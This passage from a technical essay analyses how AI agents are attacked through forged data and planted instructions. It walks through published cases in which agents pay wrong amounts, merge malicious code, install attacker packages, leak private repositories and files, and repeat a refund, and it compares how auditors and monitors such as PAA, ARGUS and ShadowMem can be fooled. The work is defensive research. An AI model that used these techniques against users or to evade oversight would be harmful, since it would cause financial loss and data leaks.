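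Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background work in which asking a person is disruptive. The invoice agent is one of these. It has all three properties, since it reads strangers' invoices, has access to the company's account and makes payments, so the rule calls for supervision whether it can pay out 5,000 or 200,000.

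## Harm from a single permitted action

Suppose the company owes Northgate Paper 490 and an invoice arrives for 4,900. Northgate is on the register and the amount is below 5,000, so the invoice agent can pay it without breaking a rule. The third premise allows such mistakes as long as the worst permitted action does no more harm than the company has agreed to accept. The company therefore has to know how much harm one permitted action can do.

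An action can pass the check and still do harm in four ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | What a tighter rule could require | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False value in an allowed argument | The agent pays 4,900 when the company owes 490 | The amount must match the company's own order | Whether Northgate delivered the goods |
| False content in an allowed message | The agent tells the accountant that Northgate has changed banks | Account details in messages must come from the register | Whether the rest of the message is true |
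| Secret data sent to an allowed destination | The agent uploads a contract to an approved file service, but into a stranger's account | Uploads must go to the company's own account | Whether a colleague has a good reason to see the contract |
| Biased choice among allowed options | The agent recommends Northgate because of a planted note | The agent must pick the cheapest quote that meets the specification | Which supplier is best overall |

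The rules in the third column check the action against fixed criteria or a record that the attacker can't write to. Where neither exists, a person or a model has to decide whether a statement is true or a purpose is legitimate, and planted text can mislead either one.

### How forged structure passes for trusted data

The simplest false value is a wrong account number in a forged bill. *SPA* (2026), which describes a design for agents that keep information between requests, points out that such a bill can redirect a payment without a hidden instruction.

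Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an attacker can often make a model accept forged versions of facts that a stranger can't choose, such as the sender's address recorded by the mail service. An agent that tries to rely only on such facts can therefore still be misled.

An email tool returns a record with several fields, including the sender's address, which the mail service fills in, and the body, which the sender writes. Punctuation separates the fields, so an ordinary program never confuses them. A model reads that punctuation as part of a long text and infers where each field probably begins and ends. An attacker can therefore make the model read one email as two by writing a body that includes what looks like the end of this email and the start of another from somebody the user trusts.

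SQL injection also works by planting punctuation, but the punctuation has to match the database's syntax exactly, and a website can make it harmless by marking it as ordinary text. Marking doesn't reliably protect a language model. Choi and colleagues found that models often treat marked punctuation, or even the wrong punctuation, as real structure.

They express the difference from instruction injection in a formula. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, with ‖ for "with … added" and ≈ for "gives nearly the same output as". The attacker can only add to *U*:

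- Instruction injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U*‖*A*) ≈ model(*I*‖*A*, *T*, *U*)
- Data injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U*‖*A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T*‖*A*, *U*)

Developers have trained models to keep *A* out of *I*, but that training doesn't address the second line, where *A* remains data and the model is wrong only about whose data it is.

### Tests on six models

Choi and colleagues first tested the models without tools. They gave each model a tool result and asked a simple question about it, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contains. Some results were records in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, and the others were simplified web pages. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data.

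| Model | Attacks that succeeded, JSON records | Attacks that succeeded, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web page figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attacks and is very rough. Without an attack, the models handled web pages well, answering at least 97.8% of the web questions correctly, compared with 81% to 85% of the JSON questions.

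A complete fake record worked much better than a few loose fake fields, which succeeded 12% to 20% of the time on JSON. The exact punctuation mattered less. On GPT-5.2, attacks with the wrong punctuation still succeeded 36% to 43% of the time on JSON, though on web pages their success rate fell from 100% to between 20% and 53%.

Stripping such punctuation from untrusted fields reduced the attack's success rate to at most 3% on JSON and 27% on web pages. But links and file paths contain the same characters, so the models then answered only 67% to 81% of ordinary questions correctly.

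Adding a random code to every field name or button number was a better fix. An attacker who couldn't guess the code succeeded at most 3% of the time. When the attacker guessed it, web page attacks again worked 60% to 100% of the time, so the code has to be hard to guess and has to change with each run.

### Attacks on web and coding agents

Choi and colleagues then attacked real products. Many web agents number the buttons and links on a page, give the model the numbered list, and keep a private table that connects each number to the real button. In the demonstration, the user asks for a summary of a product's reviews. One review contains text that looks like a list entry for a "Read More" button, with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. The model chooses that number to see more reviews, and the agent buys the product.

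The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random codes instead of consecutive numbers.

Two other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the first, a user asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer suggested in a GitHub discussion. Limiting the request to the maintainer is sensible, since anyone can comment there. But an attacker's comment includes a fake second comment, apparently from the maintainer, that recommends a software package. The agent installs the package, which runs the attacker's code on the user's computer.

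In the second, the user asks the agent to review a proposed change to a project's code and merge it if it looks good. The proposal's description contains a forged record showing that the agent has already fetched the code and found a harmless edit. The model treats the review as done and merges the real change, which is malicious. A model therefore can't rely on its context even for a record of its own recent actions.

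Similar forgeries led ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong sender of an email, and led Claude Code to attribute an ordinary workspace member's Slack message to the channel's administrator.

All of the coding agents asked for approval before running a command, and Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't identify the button. Claude Code's request described the package as suggested by the maintainer, so the user saw the same forged claim that had misled the model. Users may also not read the requests closely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts presumably deserved approval, but the company also found that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts.

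These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but Choi and colleagues give no success rates. The attacker also has to know how the agent formats its data, which is harder to find out for a cloud service than for a program on the attacker's own computer. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attacks were valid, that there was no public report of criminals using them, and that the researchers had not heard of any fix.

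### What the defences stopped in AgentDojo

To compare defences, Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 96 of AgentDojo's user tasks and added 108 data injections. They also ran 935 of the benchmark's usual instruction injections. Those succeeded in only 0.2% of cases with no added defence, and between 0.0% and 0.7% across all the set-ups. Data injection did far better:

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
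|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier scans incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model compares each action with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent follows a plan made in advance | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Each field name includes a code the attacker can't predict | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | A separate model reads untrusted text | 25.0% |
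| CaMeL, normal tracking | The same, with source labels on copied data | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit tools and arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | Labels also cover what untrusted data influenced | 0% |

The classifier flagged 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections, which contain no instructions to detect. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the 108 data injections, but only one for the right reason. It checks whether an action fits the user's request, and an action caused by a data injection usually does.

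A fixed plan helped little because the attacker doesn't need to change it. If one step is to reply to whoever sent a message, a forged sender changes where the reply goes. IsolateGPT stopped nine more attacks than the undefended agent. Some of that difference may be chance, but Choi and colleagues suspect that the component that carries out each step is more focused on the format it expects. Fixed plans have the same weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes plans with branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement can send the agent down a branch that leads to the attacker's site without changing the plan.

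Progent stopped an attack when its policy specified the argument that the attacker had corrupted, but not when the policy left that argument open. The scoring also counted some attacks as successful if a false statement reached the agent's final answer, which Progent can't block because it isn't a tool call.

CaMeL's separate model also misread the forged structure and extracted wrong values from it. Normal tracking should have caught many of these, because a value from an untrusted field should keep its untrusted label. But a bug in the implementation dropped the label when the separate model extracted a value from a tool result, so the check treated the attacker's value as trusted. Normal tracking therefore let through 25 attacks, compared with 27 when CaMeL had no policies. The 23.1% reflects the lost labels, and a corrected version could do much better. Choi and colleagues reported the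 bug to CaMeL's developers.

Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 35 ordinary tasks (36.5%), down from 83 (86.5%). Some attacks may have failed only because the agent never reached the step they targeted. For comparison, utility was 81.4% with Progent and 83.3% with random codes. Most of the attacks that got past the random codes added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a total.

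All these results come from one model and one set of attacks. GPT-5.2 is older than Astra and Opus 5.5, which may read structure more reliably, but an attacker who adapted to each defence might raise some of the lower figures. The experiment still shows that a model can resist nearly all the instruction injections in a benchmark while accepting half of the data injections.

### False statements in permitted reports

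Some agents only write text for people to read, and rules on tool calls do very little to control what that text claims. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that checks on actions don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded this problem from their goals. The false pressure reports described in an earlier section, which got past the strictest check, were the same kind of problem.

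A false report that seems harmless can also lead a person to change which actions the agent is permitted to take. Suppose the invoice agent can't edit the supplier register, but it can summarise the day's mail for the accountant. A forged email gives new bank details for Northgate, the agent repeats them as fact in its summary, and the accountant updates the register. The agent can now pay the attacker without breaking any rule, so the second premise fails.

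*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes auditing the agent's output before anyone sees it, partly because a summary can pass a planted instruction on to its reader. An audit can catch an instruction to forward a file, but it may miss a false sentence about bank details, which looks like the rest of the summary. It would be more useful to have ordinary software copy important facts from trusted records and have the agent attribute everything else to its source. For example, "An email claiming to be from Northgate gives new bank details" is true even if the email is forged, and the accountant can see what to verify.

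### Secrets sent to an allowed address

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only approved addresses. One of these is Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work and which also stores files for anyone with an account. A planted instruction could make Claude use the attacker's key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. The network check let the upload through because the address was approved.

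The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this leak in Claude's chat product in October 2025, before Cowork existed, as Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then confirmed five days later that such leaks were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same leak in Cowork in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and needed no human approval. PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records through the same route.

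Anthropic later wrote that a list of approved addresses is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, which is how it had thought of its own list. Approving an address lets the agent do everything possible there, including uploading files to strangers' accounts. To fix the leak, the company added a program inside the virtual machine that lets a request through only if it carries that session's token. This tighter rule was enough because a program can check whose token a request carries without judging anyone's purpose.

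Sending a message can leak data even when the only recipient is the user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork normally asks for approval before sending an email or Teams message, but not when the recipient is the user running it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a planted instruction that made the agent send its own user a message with external images. When the user opened the message, loading the images leaked links that anyone could use to download the user's files. The attack succeeded in all five trials, and it also worked with Claude Opus 4.7 selected as the model. This way of leaking data through images resembles EchoLeak, and blocking external images in messages the agent writes would stop it.

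Whether other disclosures are acceptable depends on their purpose. An agent may have good reason to read an employee's medical note and to email the employee's manager, but no reason to put the note in the email. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) observes that ordinary tool permissions control whether an agent may call a tool, but not which private values it may put in each argument, for what purpose or for which destination. The study tested five model configurations in 120 sessions, varying how much pressure the agent was under to disclose data and how explicit the privacy policy was. Explicit policies could reduce unauthorised disclosure, but not consistently across models. The profiles were invented and nothing left the test machine, so the study shows what agents try to send, not how often agents in real use leak data.

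Source labels can keep the note from anyone who isn't allowed to read it. But a list of permitted readers can't enforce a rule that lets the manager read it for one purpose and not for another.

### Biased choices

Companies already try to influence what AI assistants recommend. Microsoft (2026) searched web links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a promotion in an assistant's memory. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. In these cases, the prompt contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate such buttons. The companies were real businesses in fields like finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

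Microsoft observed attempts but gives no example of a customer who bought something because of one. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer worked. But this kind of poisoning would be hard to catch with source labels, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, and a system that trusts all user messages would label the promotion as trusted.

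An attacker may not need access to the agent's memory. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave 17 models a choice of products in over 80,000 trials and varied the ratings, prices and sales messages. For 14 of the models, a higher rating made the agent 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product, a much larger effect than in people. Ratings are often a poor guide to quality, and sellers can buy fake ones. The models are now at least about a year old, so newer ones may differ.

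Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, try to define what an unbiased agent would do. They call the property Judgment Integrity. Let *J(q, d)* be the agent's decision when the user asks *q* and the agent reads *d*. Now add a text *δ* that doesn't change the correct answer, such as a line in a research paper that calls the paper the best in its field. An agent with this property makes the same decision as before:

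*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

Qu and colleagues conclude that neither Progent nor CaMeL enforces this, because an agent can write an overly favourable review using only authorised calls.

The definition works well for empty praise, and developers can test whether an agent meets it by adding praise to some documents and comparing the agent's decisions. But an agent that reads plausible lies can't reasonably be expected to meet it. A false review claiming that a kettle broke in a week doesn't change how good the kettle is, so the agent would have to ignore it. A true review with the same words is useful evidence. To ignore only the false one, the agent would need to know which is which, and no rule outside the model can supply that knowledge.

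A company can still limit the loss from a biased choice by controlling the options. The loss can't exceed the difference in value between the best and worst options on the list. If three paper suppliers offer acceptable quality and their prices differ by at most 200 a year, a biased agent can cost the company no more than 200 a year. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief relies on a poisoned recommendation and commits millions to a cloud provider. A shortlist would help much less in that case unless someone had checked that every provider on it was acceptable.

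### Whether the harm is still bounded

Someone who favours limiting actions can reply that none of these cases breaks the harm bound. The proof does not depend on the agent choosing well among permitted actions, so *B* already includes the worst permitted amount, recipient and recommendation. The same reasoning applies to a single value. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) limits a separate model's answers to a fixed type, much as FIDES can, and assumes that the attacker can choose any answer of that type. If the answer is an amount between 0 and 5,000, the company should plan for 5,000.

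The reply is correct, but it helps only if the worst permitted action is tolerable, and when the agent can read secrets, it often isn't. According to the documentation that Embrace The Red cites, a single upload to Anthropic's service could carry up to 30 megabytes. That is enough for a very large customer list, so limiting the agent to one upload would have protected almost nothing. The company has to limit what the agent can read. Anthropic likewise keeps credentials out of the sandbox so that nothing running there can leak them.

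Limits can contain the harm from a wrong "Buy Now" click. If the user gives the web agent a prepaid card with 50 on it, the click costs at most 50, and many shops would take the product back. Most people would probably accept that risk for an agent that saves them time. But only the card limits the loss. On another page, the same permission to click might let the agent delete an account or publish a private draft. The check can reduce this risk by looking up the real button in the agent's private table, which the attacker's review didn't alter, and by asking the user before any click that buys, deletes or publishes something.

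The harm from merging a code change is much harder to bound, because a merge has no amount to cap. In the demonstration, the user named the change and the agent merged that exact change, so every argument in the tool call was correct. The harm depends on what the code does, and it can reach everyone who installs the software.

A stricter check can stop the forged review by keeping its own log of tool calls and blocking a merge unless the agent's fetch of the code appears in that log. The attacker can write to the model's context but not to the log. An agent that reads the real code may still miss a well-disguised flaw, and the log can't be used to detect that mistake.

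The company can bound that harm only by changing what a merge can affect. It could let the agent merge only into a test version that customers never receive, and have a person review the code before release. This takes time, and Choi and colleagues observe that checking the change by hand defeats the purpose of automated review. If the company lets the agent merge straight into released software with nobody checking, the harm from that action has no small bound, and the third premise fails.

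## Harm from a series of permitted actions

Suppose a supplier adds 300 to an invoice and the invoice agent pays it. The company can accept that loss. If this happens on 30 daily runs, the company loses 9,000, though no single payment was worse than the first. The fourth premise requires that no series of permitted actions causes more than the accepted harm, and it can fail even when each action is acceptable on its own.

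A limit on the harm from each action can fail when small harms add up. In that case, if each action does harm of at most *h*, then *n* actions do at most *n* × *h*, so limiting the number of actions also limits the total harm.

Limits on individual actions can also fail when actions do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. Reading a private file does no harm if the agent doesn't share the contents, and neither does posting a public comment that contains no secrets. But an agent that does both may publish the file. Limiting the number of actions doesn't help much here, because two are enough to cause the harm.

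### Private data in a public pull request

The best-known demonstration of harm from combining permitted actions is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). GitHub stores code in public and private repositories. Its official server for MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models, lets an agent work in all the repositories its user can open. In the demonstration, the user has several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game.

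1. An attacker files an issue, which is a public comment or bug report, in the Pacman repository. It asks for more information about the game's author.
2. The user asks Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the issue, follows it, and opens the user's private repositories.
4. The agent proposes a change to the public repository, called a pull request, and includes what it found. Anyone can now read the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

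Invariant Labs found no bug in GitHub's server, and the user had given the agent access to everything it used. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow". Even a careful user might approve each call, because reading the user's own repository and opening a pull request are both normal. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that the server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

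Invariant Labs suggests allowing only one repository per session. The check compares each GitHub call with earlier ones and refuses the call if the repository or its owner is different. This would have stopped the attack at step 3 without anyone having to judge whether the issue was malicious. Progent can't express this rule because its rules can't refer to earlier calls.

The rule also stops the agent from copying a fix from one repository to another when the user asks it to. It covers only GitHub calls, so an agent with an email tool could still send data out by email. Like the Rule of Two, it applies only within a session, so an agent that can save to memory could store a private detail in one session and publish it in the next.

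### Chains of individually harmless calls

*STAC* (2025) systematically built attacks from tool calls that each pass a safety check but together do something harmful. In later tests, one chain of three calls found a file, looked up a contact, and emailed the file to that contact. Each step is routine office work, but the file was a confidential strategy document and the contact worked for a possible competitor.

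*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) reports that the individual prompts in STAC attacks scored below 2% for harmfulness, but the complete chains succeeded over 90% of the time across eight models. The strongest defence reduced that success rate by only 28.8%.

The attacker in STAC is the user, who can write a new prompt for every step. Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of attack in AgentLAB. An outsider who can only plant text has much less control, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to indirect injection. But a check that judges each call separately can miss harm that comes from the series, whether a user or an outsider caused the calls.

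Some combinations of permitted actions can cause harm even when the agent has no way to send data out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives the example of a model that queries a patient list and then a medication database. Neither query is forbidden, but together they can reveal which patients take which medications. The study scored each call in isolation, so it left such cases out.

One defence is to write rules about the order of tool calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026) allows a database query and a GitHub project update separately, but refuses the update when it would send database records out. Listing every dangerous pair would be a lot of work, though. AgentDojo's 74 tools, for example, make 5,402 ordered pairs of different tools, not counting chains of three.

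*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the list by attaching permitted destinations to the data. This extends the reader-list rule for source labels to every kind of destination, so a summary of a confidential document can't be sent anywhere the document couldn't. The rule covers only data that the checking program can detect moving between tools, and it relies on correct descriptions of what each tool does.

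### The third refund

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, studied staged injection, in which the attacker tailors the planted text to a known workflow. The attack takes at least two causally linked steps, while the agent continues with the user's task.

In one attack, an agent for an online shop compares refunds with orders, payments and returns. Normally, it issues two refunds and notes that the shop has already refunded a third order. In the attacked run, the response to the first refund includes a passage with the claim that the payment processor returned the money for the third order, so the customer never received it. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, and they match. Three steps after the claim appeared, it refunds the third order again, for $3,612.59. Its report lists this as a problem it has fixed, and the rest of the work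 is complete, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

A limit on the size of each refund might well have allowed this one, which was wrong only because the shop had already refunded the order before the run began. A count that starts from zero on every run would also have missed it.

Liu and colleagues produced their attacks in five steps:

1. They recorded an agent doing an ordinary task.
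2. A model read the recording and designed an attack, including the text, where to plant it and what it should achieve.
3. The agent did the same task again from the start, with the text in place. Nobody adjusted the attack during the run.
4. Another model judged whether the attack had achieved its goal. After a failure, the designer could try again with a new attack, up to three times in all for Claude Code and twice for Codex.
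5. People reviewed the successful attacks.

The final set has 479 attacks, 240 on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 and 239 on Codex running GPT-5.5. The attacks cover eight kinds of work, such as code review, office documents and finance. Their goals include leaking data, changing who has access, and corrupting a report. Of these attacks, 62 used two steps, 237 used three, and 180 used four or more. The agent still produced the full result the user wanted in 387 cases, and an altered or shortened version in the other 92.

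These numbers show that the attacks are feasible, but not how often they would succeed, because Liu and colleagues kept only the successful ones. Before that selection, 505 of 834 completed attempts had worked on Claude Code and 765 of 1,236 on Codex, or about three in five on each. Even those aren't ordinary success rates, because the number of tries and the mix of goals varied. The designer also had a full recording of the agent doing the task it was going to attack, whereas a real attacker would have to guess the task and practise on something similar.

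However, when the attacker was well informed, at least one attack succeeded on each of the 320 tasks that Liu and colleagues recorded for each agent. The tools were simulated, and newer models such as Opus 5.5 and Astra may resist more of the attacks.

### Tracing what supplied each part of an action

An auditor is a check that looks back over the run before each consequential action and decides whether to allow it. Liu and colleagues built one called Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA). It examines any message or tool call that would affect the outside world, change something that lasts, or deliver a result:

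1. PAA lists every text the agent has seen and marks whether an attacker could have influenced it. Only the developer's instructions and the user's task count as out of reach. A model also extracts what the user asked for.
2. A model splits the proposed action into parts, such as the operation, the amount, the recipient and any factual claim. For each part, it quotes the passage that supplied the value and the passage that led the agent to choose it. Ordinary software verifies that the quotes exist.
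3. A model judges whether the user's task justifies this use of the text, whether the text supplied data or steered the decision, whether other evidence contradicts it, and whether it made a material difference.
4. Fixed rules turn those judgements into a decision. PAA blocks the action if text within the attacker's reach had an unjustified, material effect on one of its parts, and that text either steered the decision without authority or conflicts with other evidence.

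PAA allows the amount of the third refund to come from a tool result, since agents need to copy such data. But it flags the claim that the customer never received the money, because the agent issued the refund based on that claim. Nothing in the user's task supports the claim, and the payment record lists the order as refunded. The first two refunds agree with the records, so they pass.

A simpler auditor could block every action influenced by text the attacker could write or change. In this test, it would have blocked 84% to 100% of legitimate actions, because agents constantly depend on files and tool results.

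Liu and colleagues compared PAA with ARGUS, an earlier auditor that Weng, Feng and colleagues described in *ARGUS* (2026). ARGUS keeps a graph of which texts and actions led to which others, and uses a model to separate suspicious passages from harmless ones. It allows an action only if the harmless passages are enough to justify it and the action meets three conditions drawn from the user's request. On Weng and colleagues' own benchmark of 320 attacks, ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks.

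Liu and colleagues' test counts actions instead of whole runs. It has 3,112 of them, of which 1,140 advanced an attack. Each cell in the table gives the share of attack-advancing actions that the auditor caught, followed by the share of other actions that it blocked by mistake:

| Auditor and the model it used | Actions counted | Claude Code runs | Codex runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | All | 86.1% / 6.0% | 86.0% / 7.7% |
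| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | All | 44.1% / 32.5% | 47.3% / 15.8% |
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | Tool calls | 86.9% / 7.0% | 87.5% / 7.1% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | Tool calls | 75.4% / 48.1% | 77.8% / 20.0% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | Tool calls | 91.4% / 18.5% | 77.3% / 14.5% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | Tool calls | 89.9% / 64.0% | 90.4% / 38.7% |

The first two rows understate how well ARGUS spots attacks, because it doesn't judge the agent's final message to the user and the test counts every unjudged action as allowed. On tool calls alone, with Sonnet 5 it catches about three quarters of the actions that advance an attack, and with GPT-5.5 it catches more than PAA does on Codex. Its main problem is that it blocks 20% to 64% of legitimate tool calls, which would make most agents useless.

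PAA's false blocks also accumulate over a run. With Sonnet 5, it interrupted 5% to 7% of the ordinary runs that contained something to interrupt, and held back the finished result in 8% to 14% of all ordinary runs. It was weakest on code review, where it caught 71% to 78% of the actions that advanced an attack with Sonnet 5 and 33% with GPT-5.5 on Codex. In many of the misses, it classified the change as too minor to matter or failed to link the agent's final message to a report that the attack had already corrupted.

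Liu and colleagues replayed the attacked runs and found that in about 88% of them, the first action that PAA with Sonnet 5 blocked was one that advanced the attack. In the rest, PAA either blocked a legitimate action first or blocked nothing. They did not test PAA on live runs, where a blocked agent might try something else.

### ShadowMem's running notes

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, which keeps notes during the run instead of searching the history before each action. After every step, a small model updates short notes on what matters for security, such as the user's aim and any red flags. The same model then judges the next action from the notes alone. In the example with the strategy document, the notes record that the file is confidential and later that the contact works elsewhere, so the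 model allows the two searches and blocks the email.

ShadowMem cut the success rate of STAC attacks from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of ordinary tasks. A judge that had the same training but read the full history let through 16.7%. The reported attack rates are all multiples of 1/24, so probably two of 24 attacks succeeded against ShadowMem and four against the judge. These numbers are too small to show that ShadowMem's notes caused the difference.

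Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. The strongest attackers could read ShadowMem's notes and its reasons for each refusal, and used a coding agent to rewrite the request. They succeeded 25% of the time. In one case, the attacker wanted the agent to delete a confidential document that two colleagues were using. The attacker claimed in the request that the file was an outdated export and that the colleagues had moved to an approved copy. Nothing in the run contradicted this, so ShadowMem accepted the claim.

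ShadowMem did better against injections planted in tool results. AgentLAB's repeated injections succeeded in 93% to 98% of cases on three undefended models and never with ShadowMem, even when the attackers could read its notes. The user's request was not part of the attack in these tests, so the judge could compare each action with it. But the injections tried to make the agent do things unrelated to its task, such as sending a phishing link when the user had asked for a web page. A staged injection is harder to notice because its actions can fit the request, as a third refund does when the user has asked the agent to sort out refunds. Nobody has tested ShadowMem and PAA on the same attacks, so it isn't clear which would do better.

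### Why an auditor doesn't restore the bound

Both PAA and ShadowMem use a model to judge text that an attacker may have written, which breaks the second premise. The harm bound therefore has to include everything the auditor might allow, as with the judge in Kairos, however many attacks the auditor caught in a test.

Liu and colleagues describe two weaknesses that could let an attack past PAA. First, an attacker could write text to mislead the models inside PAA, and the researchers haven't measured how well this works. Second, if planted text passes as ordinary data, PAA can catch it only when something else the agent has seen contradicts it. The processor's false claim conflicted with the payment record. Without that record, PAA might have treated the claim as ordinary data and allowed the refund. ShadowMem failed in the same way when it accepted the story about the outdated export. Wang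 and colleagues acknowledge that their system's notes are only partly isolated from the attacker, and suggest replacing parts of the system with deterministic protections.

An auditor can also fail to answer, in which case Liu and colleagues' scoring lets the action through. A company could block the action instead, which is safer but stops the agent whenever the auditor fails.

### Limits that cover a series

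A rule can limit a series of actions if the check that enforces it can calculate from trusted records how much of an allowance the agent has used. The allowance can be a total, a rate, or a number of irreversible steps.

A limit on a total can apply to a single item, such as an order. If the check blocks any refund that would bring an order's total refunds above what the customer paid, the agent can't refund the same order in full twice, however convincing the reason. If the processor did return the first refund to the company, the company's payment system would have to restore the allowance, since a claim in the agent's context can't change it.

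A rate limit caps how much an agent can do within a period. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses a transfer if it would take a team's spending in the past 24 hours above its budget. A rolling window is safer than a calendar day because a daily limit that resets at midnight lets an attacker spend one day's allowance just before midnight and another just after. However, a rate limit alone does not cap the total loss, because the agent can keep losing money at the permitted rate until somebody notices.

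The record has to cover everyone who draws on the budget. Otherwise, two agents that ask for a team's last credit at the same moment may both get it, as with the invoice agent's simultaneous payments. Peng calls this stale authorization. It can also happen when a person takes an hour to approve a payment and other payments use up the budget in the meantime. The system should either set the money aside when it requests approval or check the budget again after approval.

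It also matters whether the check charges the budget before or after each call. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) deals with attacks that run up the bill for an agent's model and tools. Its cost limit ends the session once total spending passes a threshold, but the call that crossed the threshold has already run. If the threshold is *L* and the most expensive possible call costs *h*, the total can therefore reach *L* + *h*. Reserving the cost before each call, as *Bounded Agents* requires, keeps the total within *L*.

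When the exact cost isn't known beforehand, as with calls to a language model, the check has to reserve a cautious estimate. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that reserves the maximum and later charges the actual amount, or the maximum if it can't tell what the call used. Unsettled reservations survive a crash, so restarting the agent doesn't free the money. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, recommends a second limit at the provider in case the first one fails. For the invoice agent, that could be a monthly limit set at the bank.

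Irreversible actions need tighter limits, because finding a mistake later doesn't undo it. A company could let the agent archive as many files as it likes but permanently delete only five a month. It could also hold each payment for a day so that somebody can cancel it, but the delay helps only if somebody checks the pending payments.

To prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions, the record of what the agent has done has to include what it has read. An agent that has opened a private repository should lose permission to post publicly, including in later sessions that load its old notes. Secrets can also leak a little at a time. An agent allowed to publish a 100-character status line each day can publish 3,000 characters in 30 days, enough for a long list of passwords.

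### Thirty daily runs

The invoice agent's limits allow it to pay out 15,000 per run. Suppose it runs once a day for 30 days, the company refills the account whenever it gets low, and the genuine bills come to 40,000 over that time. The table shows what different extra limits would achieve:

| Limit across runs | Most the agent can pay out in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 450,000 |
| 5,000 in any 24 hours | 150,000 |
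| 45,000 in any 30 days | 45,000 |
| 45,000 in any 30 days, but the count restarts with every run | 450,000 |
| 45,000 in any 30 days, and at most 5,000 of it to any one supplier | 45,000 in all, 5,000 to each supplier |

An attacker who takes 15,000 a day uses up the 45,000 limit in three days. The agent then can't pay any bills, so the company soon notices, though it may owe late fees. If the attacker controls only one supplier, the last rule limits the theft to 5,000.

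An attacker who steals slowly is harder to notice. If the genuine bills are spread evenly and several suppliers overcharge by a combined 300 a day, total spending doesn't reach 45,000 until day 28, after about 8,100 in overcharges. Comparing each supplier's total with the company's own orders would stop this at the first inflated invoice.

Adding an auditor would lower the likely loss a lot. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to attempt three payments of 5,000 on each of the 30 days, and the auditor has an independent 14% chance of missing each one. About 13 of the 90 payments would go through, costing roughly 63,000 if there were no limit across runs. If the company stopped the agent after the first block, the average loss would fall to about 800. The auditor would also raise false alarms, about five to seven for every 90 genuine payments at PAA's rates with Sonnet 5.

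But an attacker who found a text that the auditor always missed could still take the full 450,000. With the 30-day limit, the same attacker could take at most 45,000.
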